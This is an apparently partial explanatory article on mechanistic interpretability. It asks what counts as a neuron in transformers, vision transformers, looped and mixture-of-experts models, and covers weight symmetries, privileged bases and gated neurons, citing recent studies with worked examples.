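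MLP neurons appear to write the massive activations found in coordinates of the residual stream, though those coordinates are not themselves MLP neurons. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that massive activations emerge abruptly within one transformer layer. In speech-recognition systems built on language models, *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) traced them to the MLP's hidden layer, which contains the neurons.

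In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extreme values depend on the first word or on its position. For each of seven models, they placed every item in the vocabulary at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items produced the extreme values there. The share was above 98% in all seven models, but the same items rarely produced extreme values later in a text.

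They attribute the difference to causal masking. At the first position, attention can use only one vector, so that vector always gets a weight of 1. The attention layer then amounts to multiplying the first token's vector by a fixed matrix, whatever text follows. This moves most first tokens' vectors in a direction that makes an early MLP layer produce very large outputs. At later positions, attention usually mixes in other tokens. Full stops and line breaks are exceptions because attention at those tokens concentrates on the token itself, which has much the same effect.

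In one small model, nearly all of the effect seems to come from a single neuron. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed sequences of five random tokens to LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, coordinate 894 of the input to the second layer's MLP was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other four. Working from the weights, they showed that when this coordinate is large enough, neuron 1417 of the layer's 8,192 dominates the output. Its squared contribution is 99.98% of the sum of all the neurons' squared contributions. Neurons in Llama models are gated: each multiplies two weighted sums, so its activation can grow with the square of a large input. In the five other models they examined, two or three neurons together dominated the output.

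These extreme values matter because they are related to the attention sink, in which the first token receives a disproportionate share of attention from the rest of the text. Mao and colleagues changed coordinate 894 at only the first token in each of ten ordinary sentences. Setting it to −7.5 or below removed the extreme values and cut the first token's average share of attention in the next layer from 0.89 to about 0.46.

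However, the share stayed near 0.89 for every setting from −2.5 upwards, including the values near 0 and 1 that are normal for other tokens. A large value in coordinate 894 therefore can't be the only thing that makes the first token a sink. Mao and colleagues also dispute part of the earlier explanation, because an approximation that Sun, Canziani and colleagues use for gated neurons held in only one of their six models.

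*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) gives clearer evidence that the copies at the first position do something the other copies don't. In LLaMA3 8B, removing the first MLP layer's output at only the start-of-text token prevented the sink from forming at any depth. Every shared unit in the layer still worked at all the other positions, but that was not enough to produce a sink. Because the experiment removed the whole layer's output at that token, it doesn't identify which individual neurons were responsible.

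Language models can work without the extreme values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models, changing one design choice at a time. An extra normalization step after each block reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 10.1 to 9.8, and the attention sinks remained. The special role of the first copies thus seems to result from current model design.

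### Register neurons in vision transformers

Vision transformers also produce a few tokens with extremely large vectors, but their positions depend on the image. These outliers usually fall on patches of plain background, where they draw attention away from the objects in the picture. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) removed them by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any part of the image.

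In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that create the outliers. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a model that matches images with text, the outliers appeared after the MLP in layer 6. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the outlier positions in a set of images. They selected the ten neurons with the highest averages from the layers before that point and called them register neurons. These neurons were active at all the outliers in an image and inactive almost everywhere else.

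For each register neuron, they then copied its highest activation anywhere in the image to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's other activations to zero. This moved the outlier to that patch. By repeating this at several patches, they could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart.

The same procedure with randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave those neurons the high activations taken from register neurons. A high activation is therefore not enough, and the register neurons' outgoing weights must matter. Those weights are the same at every position, so an activation works just as well when moved to a new one.

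Next, Jiang and colleagues added an extra token, filled with zeros, and moved the activations there. OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs without task-specific training stayed at 71.3%. Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere instead reduced accuracy by about 20%. Both edits silence these neurons on every image patch, but moving the activations keeps one active copy of each neuron outside the image, and the model's accuracy evidently depends on those copies.

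The edit helped most on tasks that depend on where things are in an image. The table gives the percentage of images in three standard collections in which a method for finding objects without labels located one correctly. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels.

| Model | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, unedited | 32.2 | 36.8 | 25.4 |
| DINOv2, activations moved to an added token | 53.8 | 57.9 | 41.9 |
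| DINOv2, trained with registers | 56.2 | 60.2 | 42.3 |
| OpenCLIP, unedited | 30.8 | 35.9 | 23.4 |
| OpenCLIP, activations moved to an added token | 30.9 | 35.9 | 23.6 |

Moving the activations helped DINOv2 nearly as much as retraining it with registers, but it hardly changed OpenCLIP's performance on this task.

Moving the register neurons' activations onto part of an image can also hide that part from the model. CLIP, the OpenAI model on which OpenCLIP is based, can misclassify an object when someone writes a misleading word on it. The writing caused errors in 50.5% of about 1,000 such test images. When Jiang and colleagues moved the activations onto the patches that contained the text, the rate dropped to 7.5%. This involved changing roughly 0.02% of the model's neurons and worked about as well as painting over the text.

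Jiang and colleagues conclude that some neurons have roles unrelated to any image feature, and that researchers cannot discover such roles by correlating activations with what an image shows. They studied mainly two models and did not examine whether attention layers also help create the outliers.

*YARD* (2026) builds on the method, using registers to reduce hallucinations in models that answer questions about images. Registers keep the overall content of an image but lose local detail, so YARD uses them in place of a degraded version of the image and contrasts them with the original as the model generates its answer.

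*Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) applied the original procedure to DINOv2 with 50 register neurons and found a smaller effect. Over 1,000 images, the procedure lowered the median share of outlier tokens by 0.0215, which the paper calls a modest shift. A modified procedure lowered it further. Comparisons like this depend on the definition of an outlier. Jiang and colleagues used fixed vector-length cutoffs of 75 for OpenCLIP and 150 for DINOv2. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead labels the longest 2% of vectors as outliers, so every model has some by definition.

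## Layers that are repeated, and neurons that run only for some tokens

The copies described so far belong to one layer and differ only in their image position or token. Some networks also reuse weights at different depths, so one neuron can process the same token several times. Mixture-of-experts networks store many neurons but run only a few for each token.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its activations from each step into the next. For example, a ReLU neuron with no bias might have a weight of 1 on the current input and 0.5 on its own previous activation. The inputs 1, 0 and 0 then give activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The last two activations differ, even though both inputs are 0, because the neuron's previous activation was different.

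To analyse such a network, researchers unroll it by drawing each step as a separate layer, so three steps become three layers with the same weights. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) treats a recurrent model this way, as a layered network whose layers have tied weights. The neuron in the example is one shared unit with three copies. Each copy feeds the next, unlike the copies of an image filter within one layer, which don't feed one another.

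### Transformers that repeat their layers

A transformer layer's input and output vectors are the same size, so the layer can be applied again to its own output. The Universal Transformer (2019) used the same weights for all its layers, and ALBERT (2020), a compact language model, also shared weights across layers.

*SPIN* (Lin, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much neighbouring pairs of layers could share in a 32-layer image network. Training failed when each pair shared everything. Among the versions with sharing, accuracy was highest, at 73.29%, when the pairs shared only their largest weight matrices and kept separate biases. The network without sharing reached 74.93%. Corresponding neurons in two such paired layers have the same weights but different biases, so they are as hard to count as the neurons of the zip-code network.

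Some recent language models loop their layers to get more computation from the same stored weights. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes Ouro, which runs its whole stack of 24 or 48 layers up to four times. Huginn repeats only a core of middle layers, and runs its opening layers (the prelude) and closing layers (the coda) once.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs at equal size. Both versions store 28 layers of 4,352 MLP neurons and run 112 layers per token, so each has 121,856 shared units and 487,424 copies per token. The Ouro version runs all 28 layers four times, so every neuron has four copies per token. The Huginn version runs 12 core layers eight times and the other 16 once, so 52,224 neurons have eight copies per token and 69,632 have one.

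A layer number no longer identifies a unit in these models. Researchers usually index a neuron by its layer and channel, as *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does, but "layer 7" of a looped model could mean the seventh stored layer or the seventh one to run. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, call each execution of a layer a virtual layer. If a model loops $L$ stored layers, layer $l$ on pass $r$ is virtual layer $(r-1)L + l$. With four stored layers, layer 3 on pass 2 is virtual layer 7, and its neurons are the same shared units as those of virtual layers 3 and 11. The activation of neuron $k$ in layer $l$ is

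$$a[t, r, l, k] = f\Big(b[l, k] + \sum_c \text{in}[t, r, l, c]\; w[l, c, k]\Big)$$

This is the usual MLP formula with indices added for the layer and the pass. The weights do not depend on the pass.

Suppose a model has 4 layers of 3,072 neurons and loops them 8 times over a text of 100 tokens. It has 4 × 3,072 = 12,288 shared units and 12,288 × 8 × 100 = 9,830,400 copies. An ordinary 32-layer model of the same width has 98,304 shared units but the same number of copies.

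Neither total is a good guide to what the looped model can do. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained models that ran a block of layers 1, 2, 4 or 8 times and fitted a formula to the models' prediction error. In that formula, a block that runs $r$ times is worth $r^{0.46}$ separate blocks, which is about 1.9 for four passes and 2.6 for eight. By this estimate, the example's 4 layers, run eight times, are worth about 10 separate layers rather than 32, so reusing the same neurons helps less than adding new ones.

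The number of copies can also vary. Ouro has a learned gate that can stop the loop early. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes designs that repeat only the attention part of a layer or only the MLP. If only attention repeats, each neuron has one copy per token.

### Does each pass do the same job?

With the same weights, two passes through a layer can differ only if the vectors entering it differ. A simplified version of the loop shows when they stop differing. Let $h_r$ be one coordinate of a token's vector after pass $r$, and let

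$$h_{r+1} = \rho\, h_r + e$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction that carries over and $e$ comes from the original input, which Huginn adds again on every pass. With $\rho = 0.5$, $e = 1$ and a starting value of 0, the coordinate goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and approaches 2. A neuron that takes this coordinate as its input has nearly the same activation on every late pass. With $\rho = 1$, the values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and never settle. Real layers add a nonlinear part that this example leaves out.

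Blayney and colleagues looked for such settling in four looped language models. They ran each model for 128 passes on 256 mathematics problems and measured how far each layer's residual stream was from its value on the last pass. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama settled quickly, while the fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting. In those three, different layers settled at different values, so the residual stream went through the same cycle on each pass.

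When a layer's input at a token barely changes from one pass to the next, the activation formula implies that each neuron's later copies at that token have nearly equal activations. The researchers measured attention, not individual neurons, and found that a layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other passes. Within a loop, the layers usually went through much the same stages as those of a comparable ordinary transformer. So each layer did roughly the same job on every pass, and different layers in the loop did different jobs.

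Early passes are less alike. In Huginn, simple classifiers that answered multiple-choice questions from the residual stream improved for about ten passes and then levelled off. Ouro's attention patterns stayed similar over eight passes and changed only after that. Since Ouro normally runs at most four passes, its drift by pass 128 matters little in ordinary use.

To check that settling itself was responsible, Blayney and colleagues set $\rho$ directly in small models trained with at most 16 passes. With $\rho = 0.25$, the attention stages stayed the same up to 128 passes. With $\rho = 1$, they drifted, and the model's predictions got worse beyond 16 passes.

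Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron a prediction neuron if its outgoing weights raise the probability of a particular set of next tokens. Blayney and colleagues point out that such a label applies equally to every pass because it depends only on weights. A description based on activations, by contrast, may hold for some passes and not others.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) found in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* that one set of weights can perform different computations. They trained small transformers to follow eight links in a ten-node graph and name the node at the end. The models ran the same two layers six or eight times. The researchers decoded an answer after each pass and found that some walks advanced about one node per pass and others about two, even within the same model.

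They then froze one model and trained a linear map to adjust the vectors entering one extra pass. The map acted on each token separately, so it couldn't follow links by itself. One version of the map made the pass advance one node in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without a map. With the same layer weights, another version made the pass advance two nodes in 98.2% of cases.

Much of the difference came from attention. In three models chosen because they showed both speeds, the researchers copied the second layer's attention patterns from a two-node pass into a one-node pass. This raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The MLP neurons may therefore do similar work on both kinds of pass, with attention supplying different content, but the experiment didn't isolate the neurons' contribution.

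Training also affects what a loop can do. Wu and colleagues trained some models to give the correct intermediate node after every pass and others to give only the final answer. With a suitable map, the models trained on every step advanced two nodes in 13.2% of cases, compared with 50.5% for those trained only on the final answer.

These results come mostly from an artificial task, and decoding intermediate answers can mislead. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* that what Huginn's hidden states seemed to contain depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. A change in the decoded answer between passes is therefore weak evidence that the neurons do something different.

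Under the three tests of sameness, a neuron's copies on two passes have the same incoming weights, unless the network keeps a separate bias for each pass. Their activations usually differ on early passes and can become nearly equal on later ones. They also have the same outgoing weights, although on the last pass the output goes to the coda or the final prediction instead of another loop. But changing the earlier copy changes the input to the later one, which doesn't happen with two copies side by side in a layer.

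### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces one MLP with several, called experts. A small learned network, the router, scores the experts for each token and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer's output for a token with input vector $x$ is

$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is its routing weight, which is zero if the router did not select it. Mixtral selects a quarter of its experts for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 6%. Some models also have shared experts that run for every token, as *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) describes.

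In an MoE model, a neuron's index needs an expert number as well as a layer number. Neuron 7 of expert 3 and neuron 7 of expert 5 are different shared units with different weights. Each has a copy only at tokens that the router sends to its expert.

An activation of zero is therefore different from one that the model never computed, although the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream in either case. A ReLU neuron with an activation of zero did not respond to the input. If the router did not select the neuron's expert, the model did not compute the neuron's weighted sum, so we don't know how the neuron would have responded. A researcher can run the expert anyway, but training has not prepared it for tokens it rarely receives.

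The two cases are easy to confuse if the software stores missing activations as zeros. Many experts use smooth, gated nonlinearities that rarely give exactly zero, so most exact zeros in their data will be missing values. Researchers studying these neurons also have to choose a threshold above which a neuron counts as active.

In a made-up example, a text has 10,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are computer code. The router sends one expert 500 tokens, 450 of them code. One of the expert's neurons is active for 90% of the tokens the expert receives, whether or not they are code.

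| Type of token | Firing rate over all tokens | Firing rate over tokens sent to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 405 of 1,000 (40.5%) | 405 of 450 (90%) |
| Other text | 45 of 9,000 (0.5%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Total | 450 of 10,000 (4.5%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |

Over all tokens, the neuron seems to fire rarely and selectively, with a firing rate 81 times higher on code than on other text. Over its actual copies, it is nearly always on and doesn't distinguish code from other text, so the selectivity comes entirely from the router. The rate over all tokens shows how often the neuron affects the model, while the rate over copies shows what the neuron itself responds to.

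Averages can mislead for whole experts too. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained toy models with 1,000 experts in total for each of two initialization schemes. Experts that represented more input features cleanly and separately ran less often overall but, with one exception, far more often when those features were present.

### Neurons or experts as the unit

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared neurons in MoE models with those in ordinary ("dense") models, using 12 models and 58 concepts such as parts of speech. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. A single MoE neuron was often enough for a near-perfect score, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The advantage was larger in models that selected a smaller share of their experts.

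They used only tokens that the router had sent to the expert, so their results describe actual copies. The comparison with dense models still isn't entirely fair, because they chose the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gives an MoE model many more candidates. Routing can also change the proportion of examples that have the concept, and this could inflate the MoE scores. Their score, F1, combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. If 90% of the tokens reaching an expert have the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" scores about 0.95.

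Herbst and colleagues argue for treating the whole expert as the unit. An expert outputs a vector, so they measured its activity at a token as the vector's length times the routing weight. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of each expert from the texts where that expert was most active. Another model used each description to pick out texts on which the expert was active, and most descriptions scored above 0.8. One expert, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

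Other evidence favours a finer unit. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron by its activations, its routing weights and the size of its outgoing weights, scoring it zero wherever its expert did not run. They selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in six models for texts in domains such as medicine and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of the selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%.

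On average, 13–23% of experts had disproportionately many neurons specific to a given domain, and together they held 66–83% of those neurons. But these experts also contained neurons for other domains, so one domain label per expert would be too coarse.

Because this score adds up over tokens, a neuron can rank highly just because its expert runs often. For example, if two neurons have the same outgoing weights, and activation times routing weight equals 1 whenever either runs, then a neuron that runs at 400 tokens scores $\sqrt{400/100} = 2$ times as high as one that runs at 100. Zhou and colleagues found that experts with many neurons for a domain tended to receive more of that domain's tokens, with median correlations of 0.37 to 0.67. After they adjusted for how often each expert ran, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38, so expert use explains a good part of the pattern but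 not all of it.

All copies of an MoE neuron have the same incoming weights. Their activations can be compared only between tokens at which the expert ran. The stored outgoing weights are also the same, but the router scales their effect. If the routing weight is 0.6 at one token and 0.2 at another, the same activation has three times the effect at the first token. Zhou and colleagues include the routing weight in a neuron's score, while Herbst and colleagues leave it out of the activation. Researchers who compare activations across studies need to check which definition each study uses.

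Some models combine looping with experts. The MoE version of Huang and colleagues' Huginn model has 28 layers, each with 25 experts of 2,432 neurons, and selects two experts per token each time a layer runs. That makes 1,702,400 shared units, but 544,768 copies per token over all 112 layer executions. A neuron may run for a token on one pass and not on the next. When the researchers forced passes 2 to 8 to reuse the experts selected on the first pass, accuracy fell on all six tasks, so the model's performance depends partly on running different neurons on different passes through the same layer.

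## Which of a network's numbers are neurons at all

Deciding whether "neuron" means a shared unit or one of its copies doesn't settle which numbers in a network are neurons. Many different sets of weights give the same output for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes, called symmetries, that turn one such set into another. If a claim about neurons stops being true after such a change, it describes how the weights are stored rather than what the network computes.

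### Reordering the neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 5 and outgoing weights 2 and −1. The next layer receives 3 × 2 + 5 × (−1) = 1. If we swap the neurons along with all their weights, the next layer receives the same two products in the other order, which still sum to 1. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ equivalent orderings, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$.

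A neuron's number therefore only gives its position in one model's weights. Neuron 1417 dominates the extreme values in LLaMA-3.2-1B, but it would have the same effect under any other number. Neuron 1417 in a separately trained model is no more likely to resemble it than any other neuron in its layer.

Weight sharing reduces the number of ways a layer's neurons can be reordered. The first hidden layer of the 1989 zip-code network has 12 channels of 64 copies each. Whole channels can be swapped, but each copy belongs to one position on the grid, and moving a single copy into another channel would break the sharing. The layer therefore has 12! = 479,001,600 orderings. A fully connected layer of the same size, 768 neurons, has 768!, a number with 1,885 digits.

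*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes the same symmetry for MLP layers. Any reordering of the neurons must be the same at every token, so an MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072! possible orderings whether the text has five tokens or 1,024.

### Rescaling a neuron

A ReLU neuron's activations have no fixed scale. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights 2 and −1, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. For inputs 3 and 4, its total is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 + 1 = 3. Its activation is also 3, so it contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the next layer.

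Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 raises the activation to 30 but leaves the contribution at 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. For the inputs 1 and 4, the total is −1 before the change and −10 after it, and ReLU turns both into zero. Any positive factor $c$ leaves the contribution the same, because $f(cz) = c\,f(z)$ for ReLU.

An activation of 30 is therefore no evidence that a ReLU neuron matters more than one with an activation of 3. Rescaling preserves which inputs activate the neuron, how those inputs rank by activation, and the product of the activation and the outgoing weight. In a convolutional layer, all copies of a filter have to use the same scaling factor.

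Other nonlinearities allow different changes. GPT-2's GeLU fixes the scale. It turns 1 into about 0.84, but doubling the input and halving the output gives about 0.98. The S-shaped curve in the zip-code network allows a change of sign, because $f(-z) = -f(z)$. If a filter's incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights all change sign, an activation of 0.76 becomes −0.76 and the network's output stays the same, so whether the filter responds positively to a stroke or to its absence is a matter of convention. Weight sharing limits this freedom too, leaving the first layer with $2^{12}$ = 4,096 combinations of signs instead of the $2^{768}$ it would have if every copy could change sign separately.

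### Rotating the residual stream

Reordering and rescaling leave each neuron recognisable, but a rotation mixes coordinates together. As Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a transformer's residual stream can be rotated because every layer reads from it and writes to it through weight matrices. Rotating those matrices to match cancels the rotation of the stream.

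Suppose the stream has two coordinates and holds the vector (3, 4) at some token. An MLP neuron with incoming weights (2, −1) gets a total of 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. The rotation that turns (3, 4) into (5, 0) also turns the weights into (0.4, −2.2), and the total is still 0.4 × 5 − 2.2 × 0 = 2. The neuron's activation hasn't changed, but the stream's second coordinate has gone from 4 to 0. If that coordinate counted as a neuron, it would be active in one network and inactive in another that computes the same thing.

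*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general derivation. Let $h$ be the vector in the stream and $Q$ a rotation, so that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. Replace $h$ with $Qh$, the incoming weights $W_\text{in}$ with $W_\text{in}Q^\top$, and the outgoing weights $W_\text{out}$ with $QW_\text{out}$. The layer's output becomes

$$QW_\text{out}\, f(W_\text{in}Q^\top Q h) = Q\,W_\text{out}\, f(W_\text{in}h)$$

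The rotation cancels before the nonlinearity $f$ acts, and the output weights then put it back, so the result fits the rotated stream.

The coordinates inside the MLP layer can't be rotated freely like this. If two neurons have totals of 1 and −1, ReLU gives (1, 0). Applying the rotation from the example to the totals first gives (−0.2, −1.4), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no later matrix can recover the 1. A coordinate system that the architecture singles out is called a privileged basis. Unlike the residual stream, MLP neurons and convolutional channels have one, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately.

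Methods for compressing language models use this freedom. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, and it is less accurate when a few values are very large. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a model's weights and the vectors that pass between its layers, which spreads large values over many coordinates. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, apart from rounding.

*ConQuR* (2026) learns a single rotation for the entire residual stream, since every layer adds to the same running total, and a separate rotation inside each attention block. These rotations can be merged into the weights before the model runs. An optional further transform acts on the activations of the MLP neurons and has to be computed while the model runs. The incoming weights can't absorb this transform because the nonlinearity lies between them and the activations.

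The normalization step before each layer must also allow rotation. RMSNorm divides a vector by its size, which rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it singles out one direction among hundreds, the one in which all coordinates are equal. This doesn't make the individual coordinates neurons.

### Inside an attention head

An attention head turns each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value reaches the first. If the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 1), the match is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Doubling the query's first coordinate and halving the key's gives 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1, which is still 5.

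The values have a similar freedom. If $W_V$ produces the value and $W_O$ writes it to the residual stream, then for any invertible matrix $S$

$$(W_O S)(S^{-1}W_V) = W_O W_V$$

as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) shows. $S$ can stretch and skew the coordinates as well as rotate them. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), two matrix products determine everything a head does: one for queries and keys, the other for values and outputs. The only nonlinearity in a standard head acts on the matches between tokens, so no coordinate of a query, key or value is a neuron in the way that an MLP unit is.

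Some models restrict this freedom. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the example of rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position. Any change to the query and key coordinates must be compatible with those rotations. The heads remain distinct units, though they can be reordered, as neurons can.

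### Coordinates that training singles out

The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B appear in two fixed coordinates of the residual stream, and other researchers had already found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than the rest. If the coordinates were arbitrary, a large feature should spread across all of them. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, each would hold about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 3%, of the feature's size. Something other than the architecture must be concentrating large values in those few coordinates.

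Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated this in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers. They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values are much larger than the others. Kurtosis should be about 3 if features point in random directions. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same vectors.

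They first replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were as strong or stronger. They then rotated the trained model's weights. Its prediction error barely changed, which showed that rounding in the computer's arithmetic didn't depend noticeably on the choice of coordinates.

They then trained models that applied fixed random rotations wherever a layer read from the stream or wrote to it. When all layers used the same rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers did their calculations. When every read and write had its own rotation, only slight traces of the outliers remained. Both models performed essentially as well as the original, so a transformer can work without favoured coordinates in its stream.

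Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the algorithm that updated the weights during training, after eliminating other explanations. Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients, so the path the weights take depends on the coordinates in which they are stored. Plain gradient descent (SGD) takes the same path in any rotated coordinates.

Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this directly by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same prediction error. This is strong evidence about the cause in a very small model, but it is less certain that Adam alone explains the outliers in large ones.

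The outliers may also be useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they let a model shrink its other coordinates through normalization. For example, RMSNorm leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, but it shrinks the three ones in (1, 1, 1, 9) to about 0.22 each. When the researchers gave a 24.6-billion-parameter model a learned scaling step that could do the same job, its largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988, and no single coordinate stayed high.

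The two explanations are compatible. Turning down other coordinates requires a large value in some direction, but any direction would work. Adam may explain why the direction lines up with a single coordinate. Such a coordinate can be worth studying, as coordinate 894 was in LLaMA-3.2-1B, but it has no incoming weights or nonlinearity of its own, so calling it a neuron is misleading.

### Rotating the channels of an image network

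A privileged basis makes neurons special to the architecture, but it doesn't guarantee that they correspond to anything a person would recognise. Earlier work had found individual units no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, after training it to recognise places.

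"Network Dissection" compared each channel in the last convolutional layer with 1,197 visual concepts, such as objects, textures and colours, that people had labelled in a large set of images. For each channel, it marked the regions where the channel's activation was in its top 0.5% over all positions and images. It then divided the area where these regions overlapped a concept by the total area the two covered. A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio was above 0.04.

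Next, they applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 channels. The rotated channels matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, even though they contain the same information, since a later layer can undo the rotation. They also tried partial rotations, and the drop grew with the amount of rotation. Training had evidently aligned many concepts with individual channels.

The 0.04 threshold is lenient, though Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds gave the same ranking of networks. A channel could also respond to something that wasn't on their list. Neither point explains the drop, because the rotated channels were tested with the same threshold and list. The test used shared units throughout, representing each channel by its activations at all positions.

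### Gated neurons

Most current language models use a kind of neuron that doesn't fit the usual formula. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU layers, in which each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. Leaving out biases, its activation for an input vector $x$ is

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_\text{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_\text{in} \cdot x)$$

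and it adds $a\,w_\text{out}$ to the residual stream. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Each neuron therefore produces three numbers at every token: the gate total, the other total and their product after Swish. Researchers usually call the product the activation, and LLaMA-3.2-1B has 8,192 neurons per layer by this count, although each layer computes 16,384 weighted sums.

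The sign of the activation is arbitrary. If the gate total is 2 and the other total is 3, the activation is about 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Reversing the signs of both $w_\text{in}$ and $w_\text{out}$ changes the activation to −5.28, but the neuron writes the same vector. Multiplying $w_\text{in}$ by any nonzero number and dividing $w_\text{out}$ by the same number also leaves that vector unchanged. The gate weights can't be rescaled this way, because Swish changes positive and negative totals differently.

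A researcher who looks only at a gated neuron's highest activations may therefore miss half of what it does. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes the word "when" if its activation is strongly negative. In an equivalent model with the signs reversed, the same neuron would promote "when" at its highest activations.

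Gerstner and Schütze classified neurons by the cosine similarity between each neuron's weight vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It suits the residual stream because rotating the stream doesn't change it. Reversing the signs of $w_\text{in}$ and $w_\text{out}$ together also preserves the similarity between those two vectors, but it reverses the sign of the similarity between $w_\text{gate}$ and $w_\text{out}$, so they used only the absolute value for that pair.

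A neuron tends to strengthen something already present in the stream if $w_\text{in}$ and $w_\text{out}$ point in similar directions, and to weaken it if they point in opposite directions. The paper calls these effects enrichment and depletion. In all 12 models studied, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, the median similarity between the two vectors was positive in early layers and negative at the end.

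In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons wrote in a direction close to one they read, using a cutoff of 0.5. The share reached about half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons, in which $w_\text{in}$ and $w_\text{out}$ are similar, while $w_\text{gate}$ points in a different direction and controls whether the neuron acts.

The gate and input weights were usually nearly at right angles to each other, yet in several case studies both detected the same concept. This is possible because two vectors at right angles can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that uses two different directions can be more selective than one that uses the same direction twice.

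Results from older models may not carry over to gated ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that depletion neurons in GPT-2 were mostly in earlier layers, the reverse of the pattern here. Gerstner and Schütze inferred what the neurons do from their weights and a few examples, but had not yet tested those roles by switching neurons off.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

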